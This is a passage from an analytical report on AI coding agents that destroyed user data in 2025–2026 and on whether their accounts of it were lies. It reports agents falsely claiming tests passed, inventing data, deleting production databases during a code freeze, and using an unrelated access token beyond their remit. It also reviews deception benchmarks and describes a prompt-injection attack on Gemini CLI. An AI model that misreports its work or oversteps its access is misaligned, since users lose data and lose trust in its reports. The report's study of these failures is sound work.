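Xu and colleagues' wording is a little too broad, because it covers statements that conflict with the real state of the computer even if the agent had no sign of the conflict. Their tests avoid this problem by giving the agent the relevant facts. For the July incidents, the fairest functional test is whether a statement contradicted information the agent had and served an objective.

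### Who called it lying

Lemkin made his strongest accusations before he knew about the deletion. He said the agent had "lied on purpose" and wrote, in a post TechTarget quotes, that it "was lying and being deceptive all day". Both remarks were about conduct such as the invented data and the test reports.

He was more cautious about the rollback. According to Fortune, he thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. He also told the magazine that all AIs "lie", putting the word in quotation marks, and called this "as much a feature as a bug".

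The press mostly dropped these distinctions. According to a subheading in Gil's article, the bot "tried to cover up its tracks", and Tom's Hardware referred to the agent's "apparent dishonesty". SFist wrote in its headline that the agent had hallucinated a cover-up, which is hard to make sense of. Covering something up requires knowing about it, but hallucinating usually means producing a falsehood without knowing better.

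Benj Edwards treated both cases as confabulation: plausible false statements made without access to the truth and without intent to deceive. The industry analyst Torsten Volk similarly told TechTarget that a model "does not know what it doesn't know" and predicts what sounds right. Both explanations work better for facts the agent had never looked up than for a test result already in its context window.

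Commenters on Gupta's Hacker News post, copied on frontpage, disagreed about whether "lying" was the right word. One, johnisgood, wrote that lying requires intent, which requires goals, mental states and consciousness, and that a language model has none of these. On this view, a model only appears to have intentions, as a thermostat appears to be "trying" to keep a room warm. Another, recursive, replied that models can have objectives, that deception sometimes advances them, and that "lying" is a reasonable word for it.

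Johnisgood's position may be right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but it applies equally to every false statement a model could make. Users need to distinguish an agent that misreports a failure it has just read from one that is wrong about a feature it has never read about. Recursive's position allows this distinction if "objective" means something testable, because otherwise any false statement could count as serving some objective, and every error would be a lie.

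Another commenter, somehnguy, had noticed that models invent commands and then admit, when challenged, that the commands don't exist. Somehnguy concluded that the model "already knew". That may be true in some cases, but a user who writes "that command doesn't exist" has more or less given the model the answer. The model's answer to a neutral question would be better evidence of what it had known.

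### Four statements compared

The false statements differ in where the truth was and in whom they favoured:

| Statement | Where the truth was | Did it make the agent or its work look better? | Does ignorance explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: the tests passed | Normally in context | Yes | Probably not |
| Replit: a rollback is impossible | Probably checkable | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI: the files were moved | Checkable | Yes | Yes, and better |
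| Gemini CLI: the files are irrecoverably lost | Checkable | No | Mostly |

Of the false statements, the claim that the tests had passed can most reasonably be called a lie. The evidence against it was normally in the agent's context window, and the claim made the agent's work look finished. Under the functional definition, these reports were probably deceptive. That definition also covers misleading reports of tests that did pass, but on invented data.

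Whether the agent lied in the traditional sense is much less clear. A model trained on thousands of finished coding tasks may write "all tests pass" at the end of a job out of something like habit, without using the test output. We would call that carelessness in a person. The harness might also have cut off the output before it reached the model.

Replit's agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. It probably could have checked this, but there is no sign that it had the correct answer in its context. The statement also made its mistake look permanent, whereas an agent trying to protect itself would have had reason to say that the data was recoverable.

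There is no evidence that the agent lied to prevent a rollback, and ignorance is a much simpler explanation. The agent could have had a motive, since a rollback also discards later work. But an agent that had learned this from the guide quoted by The Stack would also have read there that a rollback covers the database.

The agent also claimed that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This claim is harder to excuse, but it too made the agent look worse, so it was more likely a bad inference than a lie.

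**The files were moved.** Whether this was a lie depends on whether `mkdir` failed. If it had, the agent would have contradicted an error message. Xu and colleagues give a nearly identical example of deception, in which an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool has reported that the file doesn't exist. But `mkdir` very probably succeeded in the wrong place, so the statement was an honest mistake and not a lie under either definition, even though it made the agent's work look better.

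The claim that the files were irrecoverably lost also made the agent look worse. The agent carelessly treated a failed search as proof that the files were gone, but there is no evidence that it had any idea where they were.

Neither agent seems to have had the correct answer when it told its user the loss was permanent, so the two claims wouldn't be lies even if they served an objective, such as satisfying an upset user. People who rate a model's answers may prefer a humble apology to a defensive one, and training on those ratings could teach the model to exaggerate its guilt. That is a reasonable hypothesis about why the confessions were so dramatic.

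### Experiments that separate dishonesty from error

A model that gives a wrong answer may be dishonest or may not know the right one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two by checking how a model answers when it has no reason to lie. They asked a factual question neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two related questions. They treated consistent answers as the model's belief.

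MASK compares a model's answer to a plain question with what it says in a situation that encourages a false answer. For example, a model might first say that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, then give a much lower figure when writing for a politician. MASK counts that as a lie because the model contradicted its earlier answer. If the model had given the same wrong figure both times, MASK would count it as inaccurate but honest.

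The researchers tested 30 models on about 1,500 such cases. Among the ten models in their main results, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests the test measures something other than knowledge.

Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 private cases, includes models closely related to those in both incidents. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 that reason before answering avoided lying in about 95% and about 88% of cases, respectively. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 did so in about 56%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' honesty, because they count evasive answers and cases with no clear belief as not lying.

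The MASK ranking is almost the reverse of what the incidents would suggest. Replit's agent, which ran on the two Claude models, made the statement that most resembles a lie, while Gemini CLI's famous false statement was probably an honest mistake. The ranking and the incidents can differ because MASK tests how a model answers questions under pressure and doesn't give it any work of its own to report. Its scores therefore can't show whether either agent lied about what it had done.

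DecepEval is closer to the Replit case because it tests agents that use tools, write code and report on long tasks. Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 1,532 tasks. Both versions contained the same facts, but one added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a reward, a threat of replacement or a reviewer who wouldn't check the work. Another AI model judged whether each agent had misrepresented the facts, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a sample of 100.

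The nine models, all much newer than those in the July incidents, did far worse when they had something to gain:

| Type of task | Neutral version, lowest and highest rates | Version with an inducement, lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 2.2% to 23.8% | 27.1% to 80.6% |
| Coding and tests | 1.6% to 22.2% | 10.7% to 68.1% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 1.5% to 58.3% | 47.8% to 99.6% |

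The increase in false reports from the neutral version to the version with an inducement is better evidence of deception than either rate alone. A careless agent should make about as many false reports in both versions, because the facts are the same. Carelessness may therefore explain many of the false reports behind some models' high neutral rates on long tasks. The increase isn't perfect proof of deception, because the inducement could also distract the agent or seem to instruct it to mislead.

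Adding inducements sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues added them one at a time for Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell from 58.7% with one to 19.3% with four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57%. The model may have recognised the scenarios with several inducements as manipulation. Lemkin's session had some of the same inducements, including a demanding user who couldn't read the code, but they arose naturally and probably wouldn't have triggered such caution.

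Agents can also fabricate results without being encouraged to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports this behaviour in all 11 agents tested, including one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its main example, an agent fails to download a file, creates a fake one and reports success. Ignorance doesn't explain this well, because the agent made the fake itself. Gupta's session was different because his files were real and the agent had moved them.

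Even researchers who design tests for lying in AI models have trouble telling lies from confusion. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from models in 12 kinds of situation. When they had another model review the suspected lies with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. They also suggest that some of the examples still labeled as lies were confabulations, in which a model couldn't tell what had caused its answer and wrote a plausible reason instead. Given this uncertainty in controlled experiments, it would be rash to conclude from a few screenshots that Lemkin's agent lied.

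### Evidence that could settle the question

Asking the agent whether it lied is a weak way to find out. Hopkins and colleagues found that models judged more accurately when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Lemkin would have done better to give the whole session to a separate model, although even a good judge can't recover test output missing from the record.

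A complete log would show whether the test output reached the agent. The agent couldn't have knowingly contradicted output it never received. If the output did reach it, the innocent explanations would be less likely, but the log still wouldn't show whether the model had used the output.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, might show whether the agent knew its statements were false. If Replit's agent had written "one test still fails, but I'll report success", that would be strong evidence that it lied. A trace without such a line would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because models often leave out things that influenced their answers. Neither Lemkin nor Replit appears to have published a trace.

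The most informative evidence would come from replaying the session repeatedly, as with the agent's claim that it panicked. This time the engineers would start just before a test report and change only what the agent had read:

| What the engineers change | Result that suggests error | Result that suggests deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally how many tests failed | The agent gets the number wrong | It answers correctly, but still tells Lemkin that all the tests passed |
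| Remove Lemkin's complaints and demands | False reports stay equally common | False reports become much rarer |
| Add the guide's sentence about rollbacks before he asks about recovery | The agent now recommends a rollback | It still says that a rollback is impossible |

No single row would be conclusive. An agent might ignore the added sentence out of carelessness, and removing Lemkin's complaints would also make the session shorter and easier to follow. But if the agent repeatedly answered the neutral question with the right number and put the wrong one in its report, ignorance would not explain the difference.

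Only Replit is likely to have the full session, so it would have to run these tests, and it would need the same versions of the models. Engineers could replay the Gemini case less exactly from Gupta's transcript, adding the folder's real location to the output of `mkdir` to see whether the agent then told the user where his files were.

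## How Replit and Google responded

Replit responded publicly two days after Lemkin reported the deletion. Google made no comparable statement about Gupta's files, and its later changes to Gemini CLI did little to help users in his position.

### What Masad promised

In his post of 20 July 2025, most of which LatestLY reproduces, Amjad Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The press described this as an apology, though the published wording is closer to an admission. He then listed what Replit was doing about it:

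| Point in the post | What followed |
|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and production databases | A beta for new apps within days, and a new default by December 2025 |
| Staging environments, where users can rehearse a change before it goes live | Previews at the publishing stage, launch date unclear |
| One-click restore of a whole project | Nothing new was needed, because the feature already existed |
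| A forced search of Replit's documentation | Access to the documentation on 1 August |
| A planning or chat-only mode | Plan mode on 5 September |
| A refund for Lemkin | No published confirmation |
| A post-mortem | No published version |

The refund and the post-mortem were announced in a single sentence, which NDTV quotes. The post-mortem was supposed to establish the cause and "how we can better respond to it in the future".

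Masad's list didn't mention the invented people or the false test reports, although Lemkin had been complaining about false information for a week. Replit treated the incident as a deletion followed by a wrong answer about rollback, and its product changes mostly address those two problems.

### Separate databases

Replit's most important change was to separate databases. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of a Replit blog post, the company first offered this for new apps and planned to extend it to all users. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* connects the feature's beta release to the backlash over Lemkin's case.

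Owners of existing apps had to wait for a second database, and the interface change confused at least one of them. In the Replit forum thread *Development Database?*, a user reported that the database pane now said "Development Database", although the database held live user data. Another user replied that only the interface had changed so far and that Replit was working on moving existing apps to two databases. In the meantime, any person or agent who believed the label might have thought the records were safe to delete.

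On 5 December 2025, Replit announced that its new database was generally available and the default for all new apps. That was four and a half months after Masad wrote that the rollout had started.

Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that an app finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has one value in the published app and another in the editor, the shell and the agent's sessions. If an agent now ran the `db:push` command from the Replit confession, the command would affect only the development database and leave the records of 1,206 executives in the production database intact.

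For most apps, the agent can still read live records through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. The replica wouldn't carry out a command to delete every executive's record, so this protection doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The separation has two gaps, however. The first is that Replit doesn't create the production database until the user publishes the app. Before then, everything is in the development database, which the agent can change, so any real data the user has loaded has no protected copy. It isn't clear from the public record whether Lemkin had published his app. If he hadn't, the separation alone wouldn't have saved his records.

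The other gap is in publishing updates, when Replit uses Drizzle's tools to apply structural changes from the development database to the production one. If an agent has renamed the `executives` table to `people`, for example, the user must confirm the rename during publishing, "or the data is dropped", Replit warns. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of the production database, and waits for approval. These are good safeguards, but a user who can't read code may well ask the agent whether it is safe to approve.

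The same guide, which Replit updated after June 2026, tells users how to recognise an older app whose development and production sides still share one database, as Lemkin's did. It also says that on 8 June 2026 Replit shut down the old databases that copied apps had shared with their originals. Masad had promised to prevent such deletions "categorically", but removing the shared databases took about a year and may not be complete.

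### Plan mode and the code freeze

The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit had heard the "code freeze" pain "loud and clear". His answer was a mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code, which Replit released as Plan mode on 5 September. In this mode the agent answers questions and draws up a list of tasks, which it carries out after the user switches to build mode. Replit's *Plan Mode* says that the mode works without changing the app's code or data.

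Plan mode solves part of Lemkin's problem. With it, he could have asked why a batch job had failed without giving the agent a chance to change anything. But it can't freeze one part of a project while work continues on another, which is often what a freeze requires. SaaStr noticed this when it reviewed the announcement, and concluded that the mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".

Replit has since made planning and building less separate. Its guidance on when to do each now says that the agent often proposes a plan by itself, with no separate mode, and that a user who wants only a plan should "tell Replit explicitly". The guidance doesn't specify whether the harness then blocks changes. If the harness doesn't, the user is relying on a written instruction, as Lemkin was.

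### Restoring a project

Masad's one-click restore was the feature that Lemkin's agent had said couldn't help him. Replit later made it easier to find. According to Replit's *August 8, 2025* (2025), it added "smart rollback suggestions" on 8 August, which recommend when a user should return to an earlier version of the code. The announcement doesn't mention databases.

According to the rollback guide, Replit creates a checkpoint before the agent tries to fix a critical problem and after it finishes a feature. A user who has gone back too far can roll forward, as long as nobody has made new changes since. This makes it much less risky to try a rollback that an agent says won't work.

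One weakness is that an AI model writes each checkpoint's description. If an agent has replaced a broken ranking function with a fake one, the description might read "Fixed executive ranking", and the user could choose that checkpoint as the last good version. The checkpoint's timestamp is the safer guide because it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

Separating the databases also made recovery harder to explain, so an agent giving advice about it can make more mistakes than it could in July 2025. Lemkin had one database and one rollback. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a user who wants to return a published app and its data to the same point in time has to restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

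Replit seems to think it can give agents more freedom if their work can be reversed. Plushcap (2025) summarises a December Replit blog post about combining Git with databases that can be forked (copied as a branch), so that code and data stay in sync. The post also describes a future in which agents run experiments in parallel on these copies without risking the real data.

### The agent's answers and the missing post-mortem

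The documentation search was the only change on Masad's list that dealt directly with what the agent told people. The agent had access to the full documentation by 1 August, five weeks before Plan mode and four months before the new database became the default.

It covers only questions about Replit's product, though, so it does nothing about the false test reports or the invented people.

SFist reports that Replit later attributed the false claim about recovery to "hallucination". That is compatible with Masad's explanation, but the term labels the error more than it explains it, and users can't tell from it which of the agent's other statements to doubt.

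Replit doesn't appear to have published the promised post-mortem. The closest equivalent is a company blog post of about 600 words. According to Plushcap's summary, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, the post mentions Lemkin's case but mainly covers new features: checkpoints, separate databases, better use of documentation and the upcoming chat-only mode. The summary gives no command, timeline or cause. *Fast Company* also ran an exclusive with Masad, with "what really happened" in the headline. The opening, which *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes, says the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that users may overestimate what coding agents can do.

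Replit could fix the database problem without knowing exactly what had gone wrong, because a separate production database would have protected live data whether a push or a test run emptied the table. But the right fix for the false test reports depends on how they arose. A post-mortem could have established that, so the lack of one matters most for the false reports, which Replit had addressed least.

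Agent 3, which Replit released in September 2025, bears on the test reports because it can open an app in a browser and try it out. This would probably have caught an app that had stopped working. It might have missed the substitute algorithm in Lemkin's project, because the app would still have shown a ranked list, as it did to Lemkin. Users also still normally learn the test results from the agent.

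### What Lemkin thought of the changes

On 18 July Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust Replit again," in a post that NDTV reproduces. Two days later he replied to Masad's announcement, "Mega improvements - love it!" He can't have tested most of the improvements by then, so his reply is better evidence that he approved of the plan than that it worked. In another post from around that time, quoted by The Stack, he predicted that such coding tools were "gonna be awesome" within six to nine months.

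In its longer review, Lemkin's company, SaaStr, credits Replit with acting within 72 hours and says that separate databases would have kept the executive records away from the agent. SaaStr is less sure about the agent's honesty, writing that the agent would now "presumably" describe recovery options accurately. It advises companies to use vibe coding for prototypes and less important apps, and to check anything an agent says about recovery against a source that doesn't depend on the agent.

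### Google and issue 4586

The comments that others have quoted from Gupta's GitHub issue come from users. The AI Incident Database links to the issue but mentions no reply from Google, and the press coverage quotes none. Google hadn't answered Mashable's request for comment when Mashable published its article.

Gupta's correction may have made a reply seem less urgent, since the files still existed. The bug still mattered, because it could have misplaced another user's files. Gupta told Mashable by email that he found Gemini CLI "quite bad, slow and unreliable" and had lost trust in it.

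### Why checkpointing wouldn't have helped Gupta

Gemini CLI already had a recovery feature called checkpointing. According to Google's documentation, it saves a snapshot of the project before an AI tool modifies any files, so that the user can return to it with `/restore`. The snapshot goes into a separate Git repository in the user's home folder, together with the conversation and the tool call that was about to run.

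The feature was off by default. Even if Gupta had switched it on, it probably wouldn't have protected him, because it ran only when the agent called one of its file-editing tools, `write_file` or `replace`. His agent emptied a folder by running `move` through the shell tool, which the harness treated as running a command rather than editing files.

In the earlier example of budget.txt, notes.txt and plan.txt, if the agent had used `write_file` to correct a line in the notes before moving anything, there would have been a snapshot of the whole project, and `/restore` could have brought back all three files. If it had started with `mkdir` and `move`, as Gupta's did, there would have been no snapshot to restore. The protection depended on which tool the agent used, and users had little reason to know that.

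Google added a similar feature, the `/rewind` command, in early 2026. It takes a session back to an earlier message and can undo the agent's file changes since then. According to the documentation, this again covers only changes made with the editing tools, not changes made through the shell, so a user who repeated Gupta's request would still have needed another backup.

A separate change may have removed the fault that misplaced Gupta's files. By 2026 Gemini CLI ran Windows commands through PowerShell instead of cmd.exe, which had probably mishandled the quotation marks. There is no sign that Google made the switch because of Gupta. Quotation marks still caused problems after the switch, which is why kaluchi proposed a change that year.

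### What Google patched in July 2025

Google released an urgent patch that month for a different problem, which the security company Tracebit had found. An attacker could hide instructions in a text file inside a project. When a user asked Gemini CLI to look through the project, the model read the instructions and could be led to run a harmful command.

Normally the harness would have requested approval first. But users could add trusted commands to an approved list, and the harness checked new commands against that list poorly. If a user had approved `grep`, a harmless text-search program, a longer command that began with `grep` could pass the check and then send the attacker private data, such as passwords stored in the system's settings. Extra blank space in the command could push the harmful part off the user's screen.

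Tracebit reported this to Google on 27 June, more than three weeks before Gupta lost his files, and Google fixed it in version 0.1.14, released on 25 July. The "urgent patches" in the OECD entry therefore can't have begun as a response to Gupta. The patch also wouldn't have helped him, because nobody had planted instructions in his project and the commands moved his files as he had asked, except to the wrong destination.

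### Sorting the measures

The measures do three different jobs. Some prevent the destructive act, some make recovery possible, and some make the agent's account more accurate:

| Measure | Prevents the act | Makes recovery possible | Makes the account accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: separate databases | Yes, once the app is published | No | No |
| Replit: review before publishing | Yes, if the user understands the warnings | No | No |
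| Replit: Plan mode | While the user stays in it | No | No |
| Replit: checkpoints and database restores | No | Yes | No |
| Replit: rollback suggestions | No | Makes it easier to find | Slightly, by contradicting a false "impossible" |
| Replit: access to documentation | No | Indirectly | Only about Replit's product |
| Replit: Agent 3's browser tests | No | No | Partly |
| Google: checkpointing and `/rewind` | No | For file edits only | No |
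| Google: patch for Tracebit's flaw | Only against an attacker | No | No |
| Google: PowerShell on Windows | Probably, for Gupta's fault | No | Indirectly, by making a command's result match its text |

The last column contains little. Replit's documentation fix addressed the false statement that had caused the most alarm. But no announced measure required the agent to compare a report about its own work with the commands it had run. That comparison is the relevant one for the false test reports, the claim to have destroyed all versions of the database, and Gemini CLI's claim that it couldn't search outside the project. Nothing Google made public addressed its agent's statements.

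### Whether prevention and backups should come first

There is a good case for the order Replit chose, because an enforced limit works regardless of what the agent reports or tries to do. Engineers can test the limit by logging in as the agent and trying to delete a row, and the result is the same every time. They can't test honesty this way, because a model may report accurately in a hundred trials and then misreport a failed test in the next. In July 2025 nobody knew how to train a model that never gave a false account, but Replit could separate its development and production databases.

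Backups have a similar advantage. Lemkin's agent said the data was gone, but the stored history was still there. Removing the agent's access to live data was more important than teaching it to apologise more accurately.

Backups alone may not be enough, because someone has to decide to use them, and in both incidents the agent discouraged recovery by calling the loss permanent. A user who can't code often relies on the agent for advice on that decision.

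Limits also do less to prevent the problems reported before the deletion. An agent confined to the development database can still fill it with invented people and report that the tests have passed. If the user relies on that report when deciding to publish the app, a flaw can reach real customers even though a human approved the release.

The two goals conflict less than this suggests, because an accurate account doesn't always require a more honest model. The harness already has the exit code and the test runner's last line, so it could print "41 passed, 1 failed" or "no tests run since the last edit" beside the agent's summary without passing the text through the model. After a command that empties a table, it could show the user the latest checkpoint that includes the data. These would also be enforced measures, and nothing the agent wrote could keep the user from seeing them.

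Replit's database guide has a modest version of this idea. It suggests a prompt that users can give the agent to find out which database an app uses. The agent has to support its answer with the file and line where the code reads the database's address, and with the five newest rows in the main table, so that the user can compare them with the live app. The guide then explains how to make the same check without the agent.

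## What agents said after destructive failures in 2026

Coding agents continued to destroy users' data after July 2025. In four later incidents, the person who lost the data described what the agent said about it. In all four, the agent admitted the damage, and the admission was at least mostly true.

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online learning community DataTalks.Club, lost its course database in February 2026. He published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April. Its founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

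In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 of his files. The post is gone, but InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which follows a TechRadar article, describes it. Saw_Moe's post on Google's developer forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, includes an admission by Claude running in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. That incident may have happened in late 2025, because Google launched Antigravity that November.

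| Incident | What the agent destroyed | Its first known statement about the damage | Was it true? | What recovered the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The live database and the servers around it | The database was gone (when asked) | Yes | A copy that only Amazon could see |
| PocketOS | The live database and its backups | It had guessed, and deleted a volume unasked (when asked why) | Mostly | The hosting company's own backups |
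| The Reddit developer | 48,218 working files and the Git history | "I broke something" (apparently unprompted) | Yes | No reported recovery |
| Saw_Moe | The source code of a web app | It had deleted the whole folder by accident | Probably | No reported recovery |

### Two production databases

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. Grigorev had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources on his new one and began to create everything again. The agent correctly explained this when he asked. It had also correctly advised him earlier to keep his new project separate from the course platform.

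Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he copied an archive of his Terraform files from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. The old file listed the live course platform, which held two and a half years of student work. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because this "would be cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates another way, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

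The serious false statement in this case therefore came before the damage, when the agent presented the command as a way to remove the duplicates. It could have checked this with `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what Terraform would delete without deleting anything. Some of the evidence was already in its context window, since it had unpacked the archive itself. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which is partly right, but the missing file alone had only created duplicates.

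After the deletion the agent was accurate but not very forthcoming. Grigorev noticed that his site was down, saw in Amazon's web console that the database was missing, and asked the agent where it was. The agent told him it was gone. Terraform normally prints the name of each resource as it deletes it, so the agent should have known this as soon as the command finished. Grigorev doesn't mention any warning from the agent in his post or in his interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He quotes the agent more colourfully in the interview, where it calls deleting things one by one "boring", but he was probably paraphrasing.

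Grigorev expected to restore a nightly backup, but Amazon had deleted the automated backups along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. The agent couldn't have found that copy, because it could see no more of Amazon's systems than Grigorev could. If he had asked the agent whether the data was recoverable, a good answer would have been that it could see no backups and that he should ask Amazon. An agent that treated a failed search as proof that the data was gone, as Gemini CLI did with Gupta's files, would have wrongly told him that everything was lost.

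Crane's agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment at Railway, a hosting company, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens gave access to everything. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

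Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking anything or reading Railway's documentation, and that it had acted without being asked. Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing", and most of it agrees with his own account. But the agent exaggerated when it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, since the rule against destructive commands that it quoted was about Git, not storage volumes.

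The confession, as Crane prints it, also omits the token. An agent that looks for credentials and uses one meant for something else is arguably a bigger security problem than an agent that guesses, and someone who read only the confession would not learn that this agent had done so.

Grigorev asked where his database was and got a short, correct answer, while Crane asked why and got a page of self-accusation. Two conversations with different products can't prove that the question caused the difference, but it is what one would expect from how models produce confessions.

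Crane's agent also called deleting a database volume "irreversible". It had better grounds for this than Replit's agent had for calling a rollback impossible, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were piecing together their bookings from payment records and emails. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that Railway eventually recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions. Crane's article is therefore out of date about the outcome, as Gupta's first write-up was.

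### "I broke something"

The September incident had the best disclosure of the four. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It finished ten repair jobs without trouble. The eleventh required rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case his working files.

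The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written. The agent could have checked for junctions first, because the ordinary Windows command for listing a folder marks them.

The agent then addressed the developer as Craig, told him to stop and read its message, and wrote that it had broken something. No report suggests that he prompted this admission. Telling him to stop was also good advice, because further work on the computer could have made the deleted files harder to recover.

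How quickly the message came is less clear. InternetUA reports that it came after the agent had completed the task, which could mean seconds later or much later. The exact file counts may also come from the agent's own analysis. If so, they need the same caution as the list of losses that Replit's agent gave Lemkin.

The deletion also removed the stored contents of the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable and reports that Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. In July 2025 both agents had wrongly said that data was gone for good, but this time the data apparently was gone, as the agent said.

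Saw_Moe's case is harder to judge because the post doesn't show what the user had asked. The agent wrote that it needed to be "completely honest" and said it had accidentally deleted the whole web app while trying to delete one conflicting folder. It blamed a command that had been running for more than 16 minutes and "went rogue". That explanation is strange, since the command, `rd /s /q`, just deletes the folder it is given and everything inside it. The agent had run it through `cmd /c`, as in the Cursor report about a wiped drive, so a mangled folder name may be the cause, though nobody appears to have confirmed this. If the command really ran for 16 minutes, the agent could also have noticed the problem sooner. A reply on the forum apologised and said that internal teams would investigate, a fuller response than Gupta seems to have received.

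### Why famous cases give no rate or trend

None of the four agents is known to have falsely reported success after the damage. But four publicised cases can't show whether agents became more honest after 2025 or how often they misreport damage.

A case becomes public only if the user notices the loss, writes about it and attracts attention. A striking message from the agent makes that attention more likely. Fadilpašić (2026) used the agent's words as a headline in *'I broke something'*, and Tom's Hardware did the same with "Sorry, typo" in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. A false report of success is much less quotable, and the user may discover it weeks later or never. All four agents also ran on Claude models, so the cases provide no evidence about other companies' models.

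Kumar and colleagues' larger registry has 487 records, including 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did actual harm. They warn that such counts can't give a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without an incident, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

Even the proportions in the registry depend heavily on which sources are counted. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. The share rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten largest sources, many of whose records were demonstrations by security researchers.

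The number of known incidents is growing. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, counted 63 incidents from 2025 that met their criteria and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. But far more people may have been using agents in 2026, and reporters were probably more interested in their failures.

News reports can also be wrong about what happened. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76 of them, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Sources contradicted another two records. One was a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

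The registry has fields for the type of system, its autonomy, what triggered the event, the consequences and any safeguards, but Kumar and colleagues describe no field for what the agent told its user. A researcher could use the registry to find incidents like the deletion of Lemkin's database, but not incidents in which an agent wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered. Wang and colleagues mention a smaller collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with scores for overreach and deception in 44 agent incidents.

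### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang and colleagues tested whether the reported causes of incidents produce the reported harm. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to build an offline copy of an incident and a control that lacks only the suspected cause. Other models review each build, and ordinary code then checks the files or database for harm. The team built 108 replications, covering 96 incidents.

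In the Replit replication, the user reports that the executive search in a demo app is broken, and the agent's instructions declare a code freeze. Testing and production share a database, according to the project's documentation, and the test program recreates the table of executives each time it runs. An agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

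Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This makes it more believable that a test run emptied Lemkin's database, since current models will run tests during a freeze without realising that this changes anything. But it isn't evidence that a test run did so in July 2025, because the experiment's builders chose the tests as the hazard. Lemkin's agent had named `db:push` as the cause.

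The result also depends on the product. Wang and colleagues ran the same replication in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with three sessions each. Both agents asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything. They also did not repeat Grigorev's `terraform destroy`.

Across all the replications, five recent models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Wang and colleagues count 96 of their 108 replications (89%) as reproduced, which is generous because the five models reproduced only 57 in the main runs. The other 39 needed an older or weaker model, more time, or product details missing from the original build.

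One experiment bears directly on Lemkin's orders in capital letters. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the replications it failed most often, in which it caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, and tried different warnings:

| What the researchers added | Sessions with harm, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| A note of equal length about something else | 83% to 98% |
| The rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
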